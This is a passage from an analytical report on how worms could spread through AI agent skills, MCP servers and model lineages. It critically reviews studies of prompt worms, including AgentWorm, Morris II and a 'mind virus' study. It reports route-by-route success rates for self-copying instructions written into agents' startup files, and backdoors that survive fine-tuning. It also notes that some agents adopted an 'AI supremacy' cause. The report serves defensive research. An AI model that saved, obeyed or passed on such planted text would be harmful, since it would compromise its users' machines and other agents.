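Skills are much less interconnected than npm packages. About 63% of skills have no dependencies of any kind, compared with 38.7% of the packages in Robinson and colleagues' npm sample.

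The links that exist are very concentrated. The Gini coefficient is 0.925 for links from skills to other skills and 0.944 for links from skills to packages, both above the 0.87 that Decan and colleagues found for npm. The comparison is loose because the npm figure dates from January 2017.

A high coefficient also doesn't mean that a few skills support the whole collection. The 20 most-used skills receive 14.12% of the links between skills, and the 20 most-used packages receive about 8.8% of the links to packages. A skill that depends on another indirectly must also depend on some skill directly, so no single skill can reach more than 8.92% of the collection. In npm in 2018, each of the top five packages reached between a fifth and a quarter of the registry. A worm that took over the most popular skill would therefore initially expose a smaller share of its registry than one that took over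 a top npm package.

### Hidden packages and cycles

The median amplification, or ratio of indirect to direct dependencies, is 0.5, so a typical skill in the graph has fewer indirect dependencies than direct ones. But the top 1% of skills have ratios of at least 130.5, and the highest is 979.

One web-design skill names three other skills and no packages as direct dependencies. Following those three leads to a total of 1,938 components, of which 1,754 are packages. All but the original three are indirect dependencies, so the amplification, or the number of indirect dependencies per direct one, is 1,935/3 = 645. Jia and colleagues found that skills like this often coordinate a larger job by handing work to a few other skills, which call on more skills and packages in turn.

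Someone who reads only the first skill will miss the packages it inherits from other skills. Of all pairings between a skill and an npm package it depends on, 71.87% exist only because the skill reuses another skill. For PyPI the share is 73.33%. These are shares of pairings, not of packages as the paper's introduction says, and a few skills with very large dependency trees contribute many of the pairings. The web-design skill alone could account for 1,754. A more ordinary example is an npm package that 1,495 skills depend on directly and another 5,160 inherit.

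These inherited packages are the clearest connection between skills and existing worms. But if an agent followed a skill's instructions and installed an infected npm package, the worm would spread onward through npm, and the skill would only have helped it reach one more victim.

Jia and colleagues also found many cycles, in which skills refer back to each other. They report that 30.41% of "root skills with dependencies" have at least one cycle in their graphs. If the base for that percentage is the 127,891 skills that depend on another skill, about 38,900 skills have a cycle, or 2.7% of the collection. The base can't be all 524,802 skills with dependencies, because 30.41% of those is about 159,600, which is more than the number of skills that depend on another skill.

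Cycles probably don't help a worm much. The largest example in the paper is a suite of 140 skills about Bitcoin custody that refer to one another. All of them come from a single project, so a worm that could publish to that project could change them all even if they weren't linked. Cycles are more of a problem for cleanup, since removing one bad skill leaves others that still refer to it.

### Axios and the known malicious skills

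Jia and colleagues counted the skills that depend on packages involved in known attacks. One was axios, whose malicious release installed a remote-access trojan. They found 3,413 skills that depend on axios, of which 68 name it directly and 3,345 (98.01%) depend on it only indirectly.

The 3,413 skills are only 0.24% of the collection, and the 98.01% is a share of the exposed skills, not of all skills. Someone checking for axios by reading only each skill's own text would therefore miss nearly all of the exposed ones.

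Even the 0.24% figure measures exposure, not infection, because a skill caused an infection only if an agent followed it, installed axios afresh and got the bad version. Santos-Grueiro found that malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. If each of the 3,413 skills led to one fresh installation a day, about 440 installations would happen in any 3.1 hours. The true number could be much lower, because many skills probably have hardly any users, or higher if a few are very popular.

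Another of the paper's percentages is wrong as stated. Jia and colleagues searched for skills that security companies had publicly reported as malicious, including those from ClawHavoc. The search led to 194 skills, of which 168 matched a report themselves and 26 only had a dependency that matched one. Dividing 26 by 194 gives 13.40%, but they write that about 13.40% of skills inherit such signals through their dependencies, which would be around 192,000 skills. The 26 skills are actually about 0.002% of the collection, or one in 55,000.

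The paper also reports a search for risky patterns in the text, such as commands that download a program and run it. Download-and-run commands appear in 6,097 skills or their dependencies, and in 3,888 of these cases they appear only in the dependencies. Many legitimate installers work this way, so these counts are much weaker evidence of malware than the 194.

### References that nobody follows

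npm fetches a package's dependencies automatically, but a skill's reference to another skill may be no more than a sentence. If the second skill isn't already on the machine, nothing happens unless the agent or its user decides to fetch it.

Jia and colleagues write that installing one skill in a cycle pulls in the others. But they also report that existing skill installers lack systematic ways to manage dependencies, so in most cases a person or an agent would have to fetch the other skills separately. The paper doesn't measure how often agents do this. Its graph also includes optional dependencies, which many users will never need.

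An agent that does follow a reference may get a different skill from the one in the graph, because 58.73% of skills share a name with at least one other skill, and almost all of these have different contents. The graph therefore overstates exposure where nobody follows a reference, and misses it where an agent picks a malicious skill with the same name.

### Snapshots and live updates

How people get updates may matter more for a worm than the number of links. Skills often spread as snapshots, which are copied into a project and do not change when the original does. Jia and colleagues cite developers' complaints that such copies lose the record of their source and version.

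*Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) measured this copying among 137,470 skills. It found 1.06 million pairs similar enough to count as clones, and 66.8% of the skills belonged to at least one pair. In 95% of the pairs, the two skills had different authors. Exact copies were much rarer in Jia and colleagues' larger collection, where only 0.52% of skills were identical to another, so people evidently change skills after copying them or write variants of the same thing.

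Suppose a worm steals a publisher's login and adds itself to a popular skill. People whose tools follow the original will get the infected version at the next update, but people who copied the skill earlier won't. The worm can't change those copies unless it also steals each copier's login. A new version therefore spreads more slowly among copied skills than through npm, where many projects accept new releases automatically.

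Snapshots become a disadvantage if people make them while the bad version is available. Removing the original from the registry doesn't affect the copies, and the people who made them may never hear about the problem. Jia and colleagues found that another project's repository still contained copies of two skills that security companies had reported as malicious, and that other skills could refer to these copies. They told the developers. They also found a skill that still referred to postmark-mcp, the server that secretly copied its users' email.

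*Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* suggests how difficult it would be to trace copies like these. Starting from 938 skills with security-relevant code, the study found 6,376 related skills by 2,301 authors. Most of the related skills had a different author from the starting skill. "Security-relevant" doesn't mean malicious, and a related skill may not contain the same problem. But if even a small share of a group of related skills like this were infected, a registry would have to deal with many separate owners.

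So snapshots would probably lower a worm's reproduction number but make the worm harder to get rid of. Old copies could start a new outbreak months later if the worm didn't depend on a server that had since disappeared.

A copied skill can still bring in new software. Jia and colleagues found installation instructions that don't specify a version, so the agent installs whatever the package registry currently offers. A year-old skill can therefore install a package that an attacker published this morning.

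Neither study measured whether users' tools keep snapshots or update live, so it's unclear how many users have each. A skill registry that moved its users from snapshots to live updates would get security fixes to them faster, but it would also become more like npm in how a worm could spread through it.

### How many MCP servers there are

Published counts of MCP servers differ by a factor of more than 100, mostly because researchers counted different things. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) collected 67,057 entries from six registries in the summer of 2025. A server that appeared in three registries was counted three times.

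At about the same time, Guo, Hao and colleagues collected entries from six listing sites for *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025). They had 16,950 servers after merging duplicates, and 8,060 after discarding empty projects, unchanged copies and others they considered low in value.

Most of the difference between the two studies' totals, 67,057 and 16,950, is probably due to duplicate listings. Guo and colleagues' six sites had 47,426 listings before merging, close to the 52,539 that Li and Gao had from the four of their registries that only link to projects elsewhere.

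The figure of 8,060 is less certain because Guo and colleagues say they excluded projects with no changes in the past 12 months, yet report that 21.9% of the servers they kept had been inactive for over a year.

Two later studies counted other populations. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) looked for servers that anyone could contact over the internet and confirmed 640. It also cites an estimate of over 21,000 such servers from Censys, a company that scans the internet. That estimate is close to the registry count only by coincidence, since most registry entries are for packages that people run on their own machines.

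| Who counted | When | Servers | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | June–July 2025 | 67,057 | Entries in six registries, including repeats |
| Guo and colleagues | July–September 2025 | 16,950 | Entries on six sites, after merging repeats |
| Guo and colleagues | July–September 2025 | 8,060 | The same entries, without those judged invalid |
| Censys, as given by Padilla | May 2026 | Over 21,000 | Addresses on the public internet |
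| Padilla | July 2026 | 640 | Servers that answered correctly over the internet |
| Kraishan | August 2026 | 21,643 | The official registry |

Servers on the internet also appear and disappear quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed in one scan, 193 (41.6%) were missing three days later, though some may only have been down temporarily. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found a slower decline, in which the share of working remote servers fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over 12 weeks.

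How far a worm could get depends more on how many people use each server and how many publishers it could reach than on these totals. Most servers probably get little use. Kraishan found that about half of the servers with available code had no stars on GitHub. Padilla's count leaves out servers that run on users' own machines, and those servers are the most likely to have a publishing credential nearby.

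### Shared libraries and overlapping registries

MCP servers depend heavily on the registries where worms already spread. Guo and colleagues found that 55.0% of the 8,060 servers they studied were written mainly in JavaScript and 38.3% in Python, the languages that npm and PyPI respectively serve. Many of these servers use the same few libraries to check data and make web requests. Axios is one of these libraries, so its compromise exposed MCP servers as well as skills.

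The paper also warns that Java servers rely heavily on a framework called Spring. But the sample includes only 126 Java servers, so a bad release of Spring would affect few MCP servers compared with a bad release of one of the popular JavaScript libraries. Like the simpler npm graphs, these library counts don't show which versions the servers would accept.

Li and Gao found that 99.16% of the entries in the four link-only registries they studied pointed to GitHub. Somebody who takes over a popular repository can therefore change what several registries offer without touching the registries themselves. Removing a server from one registry leaves it listed on the others.

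How much the sites overlap is unclear. Guo and colleagues report in their introduction that 41.9% of projects appear on more than one site and 6.9% on at least four, but later in the paper they give 32.3% and 5.5%. Neither pair fits the paper's table, in which the six sites have 19,346 valid listings for 8,060 distinct servers, an average of 2.4 each. Even with the higher percentages, the average couldn't exceed about 2.0. The overlap is probably larger than either pair suggests, unless some sites list the same server twice.

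The sites do little to check that a listing still belongs to its original owner. Li and Gao found 1,379 links that no longer worked. In 212 of these cases, the owner's GitHub account was gone and a stranger could have registered its name. Another 304 listings used the old name of a renamed account, which was also available. Together, these two groups make up about 1% of the listings on the four sites. Someone who registers such a name can publish under it without stealing a login, but many of the projects were abandoned and may have had few users left.

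Li and Gao checked 5,659 configuration examples displayed on one site and found nine GitHub tokens that developers had pasted in by mistake. Five of them still worked in July 2025. When Li and Gao repeated the search later, they found only one token, which had expired.

Names can also mislead people who choose a server from a list. Li and Gao found 408 groups of npm packages whose names differed only in an addition such as "mcp", and report that 80.6% had different maintainers. Most of these are probably independent attempts to connect the same product to agents. But a user who sees several of them can't easily tell which one is official, a problem that also affected the victims of postmark-mcp.

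### Changes behind an unchanged name

An MCP server can change after a user has checked it, while keeping the same name. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the official registry that had more than one version. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or internet address at some point. Kraishan classifies 40.6% as having changed silently, meaning that the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed.

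Most of these silent changes are less worrying than they sound, because any edit to a description counts, and 36.4% of the servers had one. The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host are more serious, since existing users would start sending data to the new host without warning. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but the registry gives users no way to tell a routine move from a takeover.

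None of the registry's 72,606 version records includes the descriptions of a server's tools, the text that most affects the model. An attacker who changed only those descriptions would leave no trace in the registry. *MCPEvol-Bench* examined the tools themselves and found that 54.6% of the original ones had been modified or withdrawn by the latest version. Because ordinary changes are so common, alerts for every altered tool would mostly be false alarms.

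Two studies found little evidence that attackers have used tool descriptions so far. Kraishan extracted 69,027 tool definitions from servers' code and found none with obvious hostile instructions. Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, most of which were demonstrations. Both studies searched for known kinds of wording, so they could have missed better-disguised instructions.

A change to a remote server reaches all its users at once, because they have nothing to install. A popular remote server would therefore be an efficient way to distribute hostile text. But the server's code runs on the operator's machine, not the user's, so a worm would have to get the user's agent to copy it. A new version of a locally run server can include code that does the copying itself, as the npm worms do.

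### How applications configure and pin servers

The effect of a bad server version also depends on the application that connects to it. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) used a language model to classify the code of 1,723 open-source applications. In a manual check of 30 applications, the classifications were 96.5% accurate.

Of the applications studied, 85.2% keep their list of servers in a file, but only 30.7% of those use the most common file name. There is also no standard database of vulnerable MCP servers. An outsider therefore can't easily find out which applications use a given server, which is one reason nobody has drawn a graph like npm's for them. Most of the applications (81.1%) use an official software kit to communicate with servers, but there are separate kits for at least seven programming languages, so a bad release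 of one wouldn't reach all of these applications.

Only 37.2% of the applications make the user approve a tool call before it runs. Another 20.0% have neither an approval step nor a way for the user to limit which servers or tools are active. In those applications, an agent that obeyed a hostile instruction could call any tool it had, including one that publishes or sends messages.

These percentages probably understate how well users are protected, because they count each application equally regardless of how many people use it. Li and Gao tested four well-known applications, including Cursor and Claude Desktop, and found that they ask for approval by default, although users can turn this off. Even with approval turned on, a malicious server on the user's machine can run code as soon as it starts, before the agent has called any tool.

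*Scanning the Harness* (2026) measured whether coding agent setups fix the version of each MCP server, which Majeed and colleagues didn't measure for applications. Of 1,063 setups with MCP configuration, 260 (24.5%) launched at least one server package without specifying a version, so the version they ran depended on the package registry.

Kraishan reports that 2.96% of servers have unpinned dependencies, meaning that their own code depends on a library without properly fixing its version. This is much lower than the 24.5%, which is not directly comparable because it concerns people who run servers. Kraishan's scanner also seems to look for dependencies with no version limit, so it would probably pass a server that accepts any new minor version of a library, although that is often enough to let a bad release in.

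*Scanning the Harness* recommends specifying the server's version and adding a lock file for the libraries the server uses. With a remote server, the user can pin only the address, because the operator decides what runs there.

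## Lineage studies of models and datasets

A model's lineage is the record of which models and datasets it came from. It resembles a package's dependency graph, except that npm fetches a project's dependencies again at each fresh installation, while most models take what they need from a parent only once, when somebody makes them. A model can therefore have hundreds of ancestors that can no longer affect it.

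### How one model descends from another

In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model, the parent, further on new examples. Some developers publish only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works on top of the parent. Merging combines the weights of several models. Compression, usually by quantization, stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. In each case, the new model, or child, starts from its parent's weights.

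A model can also learn from another model's output. The older model may write training examples or rate and filter examples from elsewhere. In distillation, the developer trains the new model to imitate the older one. No weights pass between the two models, so they can have different designs.

Researchers mostly reconstruct lineages from what publishers write. A Hugging Face page has a field for the model's parent, and the publisher's description of the model, called the model card, often names the parent too. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (Podstawski, 2026) found that reading the card identified parents almost as well as the best graph-based method. It also found that three of the benchmark's four graphs used different identification numbers from the files they came with. Software that combined the graphs with those files attached family relationships to the wrong models, even though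 each file passed routine checks.

Papers and training code add detail, especially about training data. If nobody documented a model's origins, researchers can compare its weights with those of other models. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents one such method, counts at least ten papers in which signs of shared ancestry survived changes such as fine-tuning, merging and compression. Comparing weights reveals much less when one model was trained on another's output.

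### Large families and short chains

Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, traced the fine-tuning chains of models used in applications. They started with 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, about half of which listed the models they used. From those lists they collected 2,975 models, which they call base models, although 42.8% were fine-tuned from other models. They then used a program to follow the declared fine-tuning links in both directions, which brought the total to 109,211 models.

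Of these, 98,436 (90.1%) descend from 161 base models, an average of about 611 each. Family sizes vary widely, and 26 models have more than 1,000 descendants.

The 90.1% partly reflects how the researchers built the sample. Every model in it is either used by an application or related to a model that is, and the 161 are the base models with the widest families. A model with no declared relatives could be included only if an application used it directly. So the study doesn't show that 161 models underlie 90% of Hugging Face, which had 2.9 million model repositories by July 2026.

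Most of the families go no more than two steps deep. The longest chain has 40 steps, but a single developer could produce one that long by publishing every stage of an experiment. In npm, one installation brings in a bad release from six levels down, but for a fault to descend six levels of fine-tuning, people have to train and publish six models, one after another.

Ma and colleagues found far fewer links between datasets. Only 68 of the 2,406 datasets they started with had a recorded connection to another dataset, and no chain of connections was longer than one step. The researchers blame poor documentation, so the low number is weak evidence that people rarely reuse datasets.

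### The ancestors of a single model

Two audits from 2026 worked backward from finished models to trace everything that went into them. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) studied four releases with unusually good public documentation. They had an AI agent read each release's papers, model cards and code, then repeat the search for each model and dataset it found. For Olmo 3 Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the agent found 409 upstream models and datasets, up to eight steps away. Even the developers had not known about some of the connections found in the four releases.

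Very few of these connections involve inherited weights. Another AI model checked the evidence, and it confirmed 1,654 relationships across the four releases:

- 813 link a model to its training data.
- 350 are operations on the training data, in which another model typically wrote, filtered or changed it.
- 28 are inherited weights.
- 463 concern evaluation or methods, and had no direct effect on the weights.

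Only four of Olmo 3's 481 confirmed relationships are inherited weights, while 209 concern evaluation or methods. The 409 upstream items therefore probably include many test sets and other influences that couldn't have passed a fault into the model. But a study that follows only fine-tuning links misses most of the ways recent models affect each other.

Llama 3 is a typical indirect ancestor of SmolLM3, a small open model. Developers used a Llama 3 model to rate web pages for educational value, then trained a filter on the ratings. They used the filter to select pages for a mathematics dataset, and developers trained SmolLM3 on that dataset. SmolLM3's model card doesn't mention Llama. Along this path, Llama influenced only which pages were kept, and none of its own text had to reach SmolLM3. A path in a lineage graph therefore doesn't mean that any particular content travelled along it.

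In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 dependencies of 13 kinds, with ancestors up to nine steps away. A second researcher reclassified a sample of 285 dependencies and nearly always agreed. The 15 families include the four that Adhikesaven and colleagues examined, but the two studies' results are very different.

| Model | Upstream items found by the AI agent | Greatest depth | Items in the hand-made map | Greatest depth |
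|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 409 (Instruct version) | 8 | 681 | 8 |
| Nemotron 3 | 465 (Super version) | 5 | 259 | 9 |
| SmolLM3 | 78 (Base version) | 3 | 418 | 7 |
| DR Tulu | 17 | 2 | 104 | 9 |

Different counting rules explain some of the difference. The hand-made maps cover whole families, count websites and include the family's own parts, but they stop whenever they reach another major model. The AI agent's figures are for single versions. Still, a sixfold difference for DR Tulu is too large to treat these totals as precise, and the 409 is best read as what one search found under its own rules.

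### What the records leave out

Both audits use only what developers disclose, so their totals are lower bounds on the number of connections. The map for GPT-4 has 38 items, against 681 for Olmo 3, mainly because OpenAI published much less about how it made the model. Open models have gaps too. Hong and colleagues found unnamed sources in every family except Alpaca, which has the smallest map.

More than 60% of all models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, according to an earlier study that *modelDNA* cites. Some of these models were trained from scratch and have no parent, so the share with a hidden parent is lower, possibly much lower.

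Records that name a model's parent often omit how the model was made from it. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and reuse method were empty. They trained a program to predict the missing entries from each model's settings file and tags. With the predictions filled in, the number of chains whose methods they could trace roughly quadrupled, from 31,795 to 131,788. The abstract reports this as an expansion of 75.9%, which is the newly traceable chains' share of the final total. The new entries are predictions, and they don't identify any missing parents.

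A model's entry can list every direct parent and still leave out earlier ancestors. In *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) map 908,449 models with declared relatives and describe a merged model that lists three parents but has 19 ancestors. Their map leaves out distillation and training data, so the true number may be higher.

An attacker who uploads a tampered copy of a model can leave the parent field empty or enter a false parent, so lineage records are more useful for tracing honest people's reuse of a bad model than for finding the attacker's own copies.

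### What passes from parent to child

A child model can inherit a problem through its weights or training, through files copied from the parent's repository, or through a live reference (an instruction to fetch whatever the parent's repository currently holds).

| Route | What passes | What happens if the parent changes later | Could it carry a self-copying payload? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights or training | Learned behaviour | A finished child stays the same | Not by itself, since somebody has to make each new model |
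| Copied files | Loader code, chat templates and settings | The copy stays the same | Yes, if the copy keeps the code or text intact |
| Live reference | The parent's current contents | The child's users may get the change | Yes, if the new contents include one |

There is good experimental evidence that faults pass down through weights. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers planted backdoors (faults that stay hidden until a certain input triggers them) in Qwen and Llama models, and the backdoors survived fine-tuning. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested compression, and the backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time in every version. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that checking the full-precision parent doesn't show that the compressed child is safe.

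Behaviour can also pass from one model to another through output without anybody intending it. Hong and colleagues found an example in Anthropic's technical report on Claude 4. Anthropic had collected text from the web that included false statements by Claude 3, and an early version of Claude 4 repeated them.

None of this is a worm, because a person decided to make each of these models. As far as the case reports from Hugging Face show, none of the malicious models there relied on a fault the model had learned.

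The evidence on copied files is more indirect. The study of missing metadata found that settings files pass from parent models to child models with edits. Throughout, 68 settings survived, while developers removed many general ones and added others for the new task. The paper reproduces one chatbot's settings file, which still includes the name of the Microsoft model it came from.

Licence records suggest that many developers don't reproduce the parent model's whole repository when they publish a derived model. Han and colleagues found that 56.67% of adapters lacked a licence, compared with 4.49% of their parents. Among fine-tuned models, 25.92% lacked one, compared with 10.22% of their parents. However, a missing licence entry doesn't prove that other files are missing.

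Loader code and chat templates are the important files for a worm, but neither audit has a category for copied code or templates, so their totals don't show how widely a malicious file would be copied. Even a widely copied file would be a worm only if it caused further copies without people making them, unlike the TrojanPony skills, which people forked themselves.

Live references work most like package updates. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) explains that if an application requests a model by a name that always points to the latest version, its behaviour can change without any change to its own code. Users can avoid this by naming a fixed version where the service offers one. But *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that models lack much of the protection that packages have, such as lock files. If a company replaces a model that it runs on its own servers, customers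 may be unable to return to the old one.

Adapters are a partial exception to the rule that finished models don't change. When an adapter is published without its parent's weights, the user's software has to load the parent separately and may fetch its current version. Training recipes can also depend on outside data that may change. Adhikesaven and colleagues found published training mixtures with placeholder rows, which a script fills by downloading data from other publishers. They also found that the dataset released for reproducing one Olmo 3 model changed after the model was trained. The change didn't affect the finished model, but anyone who repeats the training now will get slightly different data.

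One public case shows how a live reference could deliver malware. In November 2026, the owner of two fake models on Hugging Face changed the models' chat templates after publishing them, so people who downloaded the models before and after the change got different files. But the attacker owned those models from the start. In none of the hub cases described earlier did an attacker take over a parent model and spread malware to users of a model derived from it.

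### How many descendants a bad parent would reach

Finished models don't change when their parent does, so the 98,436 descendants are a poor estimate of how many models a newly compromised parent could infect. If those descendants appeared evenly over three years, the average base model among the 161 would have gained roughly four a week. If an attacker replaced such a model with a bad version for three weeks, the length of time the malicious Paperclip skills stayed up, people would make about 12 new descendants from it. Its roughly 600 older descendants would be unaffected unless they used a live reference.

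Even 12 may be too many, since some new models are built from a descendant rather than from the base model. For the most popular base models, the number would be much higher. The calculation also leaves out people who download the bad version only to use it, who probably outnumber those who publish derivatives.

Cleanup would be harder than with a package. If Hugging Face removed the bad parent, the new derivatives would stay online under other people's accounts, and Hugging Face could find them all only if their publishers had recorded the parent correctly.

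### What users say they would do

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their software. The questions about lineage included how they would identify which of their own models or applications were affected if a parent model turned out to have a bias or a security flaw.

Publishers and users would both mostly test how their own models behave. One publisher would "run targeted evaluations on my model". Publishers were more likely than users to mention tracing dependencies, while users put more weight on fixing or limiting the problem. One user would contain the problem, classify it, run tests and switch to another model if necessary.

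Behavioural tests are a sensible response to bias, which should show up in ordinary use. They are less reliable for finding a backdoor, since a tester who doesn't know the trigger may see nothing wrong. If the problem is malicious loader code, testing could even be harmful, because loading the model may run the code. The question covered bias and security flaws together, so the answers don't show what people would do about malware in particular.

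Many respondents would have trouble finding out that they were affected. Only 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users had been able to trace a model further back than its immediate parent. The main obstacles were information scattered over several sites (54.0% of publishers and 42.1% of users) and undocumented base models (40.0% and 45.3%). To verify a parent, only 24.0% of publishers and 14.7% of users inspect the weights or do a manual audit, while more rely on the tags and model cards that the publisher filled in.

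The true figures for tracing may be lower. Only about 7% of the publishers and 5% of the users whom Ajibode and colleagues invited took part, and people who care about where models come from were probably more likely to answer.

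## Experiments with self-copying instructions

In every worm described so far, ordinary code did the copying. A text could also spread if the agents that read it passed it on. Researchers have tested this in laboratories since 2024 and found that it can happen, sometimes through several agents in a row. But some models refuse to pass the text on, and with others it gradually loses its meaning as they copy it.

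### The first prompt worms

One of the earliest experiments, *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), simulated up to one million agents that all ran LLaVA-1.5 and chatted in random pairs. The researchers gave one agent a doctored image, and after 27 to 31 rounds nearly all the agents were infected and behaving harmfully. The simulation made this easier because the agents passed on the image itself, not a description of it, and because they shared a model, so an image that worked on one agent was likely to work on the rest.

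A month later, *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) presented Morris II, a worm for AI email assistants. These assistants store incoming messages and look them up when writing replies. A hostile message could get an assistant to send a new email containing private information and a copy of the message's instructions, which would spread the worm to the next assistant.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, summarises the updated 2025 results, which were based on 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five of the emails an assistant wrote compromised a new assistant. Over 20 hops, the rate of successful copying stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The one-in-five figure is probably lower than these copying rates because an assistant can pass on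 a hostile message only when it looks that message up.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested instructions that pass directly from one model to another. They used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and their tests included simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents. The instructions spread through the town in one condition and died out in another.

All of these models are now old, and most of the simulated agents could do little except talk. The 2026 experiments used more realistic agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), for example, reports that self-copying instructions spread between different agent frameworks through files that agents keep from one session to the next.

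### AgentWorm

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network, where the agents could talk to each other through a simulated chat channel. Each agent can edit its own instruction file by default.

The researchers infected one agent by putting the worm's text in its instruction file. That agent then tried to get a second agent to save the text too. The text travelled in a skill, on a web page, or in a chat message that the infected agent had to write itself. A trial succeeded only if the second agent saved the text, carried out its harmful step after a restart and then offered the text to others during ordinary conversation.

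Of the 2,250 trials, 63% succeeded. The rate was 84% for MiniMax-M2.5, 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 56% for both GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super, and 40% for Kimi-K2.5. Skills were the most successful route at 82%, compared with 55% for chat messages and 51% for web pages. Even with Kimi-K2.5, 53% of the skill trials succeeded.

The 63% figure is an imperfect measure of how readily the text spreads. An agent that refused the harmful step counted as a failure even if it passed the text on, and agents passed it on in 73% of trials. But the infected agent could make up to three attempts, each with up to eight turns of conversation. Only 46% of first attempts succeeded, averaged over the five models.

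In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the success rate was 69% when the harmful step was to collect information about the machine, but 57% when it was to fetch further instructions from an attacker's server. These figures don't quite support their conclusion that success depends entirely on the route and not on what the text makes an agent do.

Secondary accounts often give a success rate of 85%, which comes from the first version of the paper. In the second version, the rate was 64.5% across 1,800 trials with four models. The project's website, *ClawWorm*, summarises that version under the worm's earlier name. The current version adds Nemotron-3-Super, whose 56% success rate lowers the average to 63%. The 85% figure is close to the current rate for MiniMax-M2.5 alone, so it is a poor guide to how other models behave.

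### Why fidelity matters

Zhang and colleagues ran chains of up to five hops, 30 chains for each route, to see how much a text degrades when models restate it. The chains apparently ran on MiniMax-M2.5, the paper's default model and the most compliant. The table compares them with the single trials on the same model, in which the second agent received the text from an agent that the researchers had infected themselves.

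| Route | Agents that passed the text on in single trials | Success per hop in chains | Average chain, out of 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared skill | 97% | 96% | 4.8 |
| Web page | 87% | 86% | 4.1 |
| Chat message | 99% | 74% | 3.0 |

Chat messages did best in the single trials but worst in the chains. As agents restated the text, orders turned into suggestions and the instructions became vaguer, so later agents were less likely to act on them. The skill and the web page lost almost nothing, because every agent read the same file.

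If the rates per hop stayed constant, 66% of the skill chains would survive ten hops, compared with 5% of the chat chains. The chat figure would probably be lower in practice because the text keeps getting worse. Even short chains can branch into a large outbreak, and Zhang and colleagues use their success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 agents.

The skill route is reliable, but defenders could shut it down fairly easily. The infected agents recommended the same skill to each other instead of publishing new copies. The wake-up skill that VirusTotal found contains similar instructions. If a registry removed the shared skill, infected agents would keep recommending it, but nobody could install it. Removal wouldn't clean the agents that already had the text. In all 90 trials of a separate test, the text was still in the agent's instruction file after five restarts.

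Zhang and colleagues also tried the skill route on Hermes Agent, a framework from a different developer. They had to adapt the attack because Hermes scans skills at installation and loads a skill's full instructions only when the agent requests them. The adapted version succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with MiniMax-M2.5, compared with 91% for the same model and route on OpenClaw. With so few trials, the 57% could be off by about 12 percentage points either way. The success rate clearly fell, but the weakness isn't limited to OpenClaw.

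### The mind virus study

In August 2026, researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the Swiss university EPFL and Anthropic published *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues), a study of texts that spread by persuasion. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it pass it on. The researchers had an AI model write candidate texts and improve them over several generations, keeping those that spread best. The spread rates they report therefore apply to texts selected for spreading well, not to typical hostile messages.

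The first setting was a team of six coding agents with a shared task list. The researchers infected one agent and allowed it only to send messages. Some texts promoted fairly harmless causes, such as whale welfare, and others promoted harmful ones, such as AI supremacy over people. An agent counted as infected if, at the end, its own notes clearly advocated the cause.

The harmless causes spread in nearly all the models tested. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash also adopted the cause of AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Some infected Gemini agents abandoned their coding and discussed converting or shutting out teammates that hadn't joined, although seriously harmful actions were rare.

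Most of this spread came directly from the first infected agent. When that agent could message only one teammate, which then had to persuade the others, adoption was low. The team experiment is therefore better evidence that one agent can disrupt its teammates than that an idea can spread through a long chain of agents.

The second setting tested longer spread, along a chain of agents that met in pairs. The agents forgot each conversation after it ended, so the text could survive only in their files. The researchers modelled the agents on OpenClaw, so each had an editable guidance file that it loaded at startup. The four texts they tested made agents take actions ranging from advertising a cryptocurrency token in a file to deleting a user's files. All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

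| Agent carrying the text | Meetings that infected the next agent | Meetings in which the carrier failed to pass it on |
|---|---|---|
| Infected by the researchers | 61% | 1% |
| Infected by another agent, with the text in its startup file | 55% | 23% |
| Infected by another agent, with the text in a different file | 17% | 68% |

Of the agents infected by another agent, 88% had saved the text in the startup file. Across both groups, about half of later meetings led to a new infection, so each infected agent would have to meet more than two others for the outbreak to grow. The rate in the last row is low because an agent that doesn't see the text at startup usually overlooks or ignores it. This makes the startup file the most important one to protect.

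### Which agents resisted

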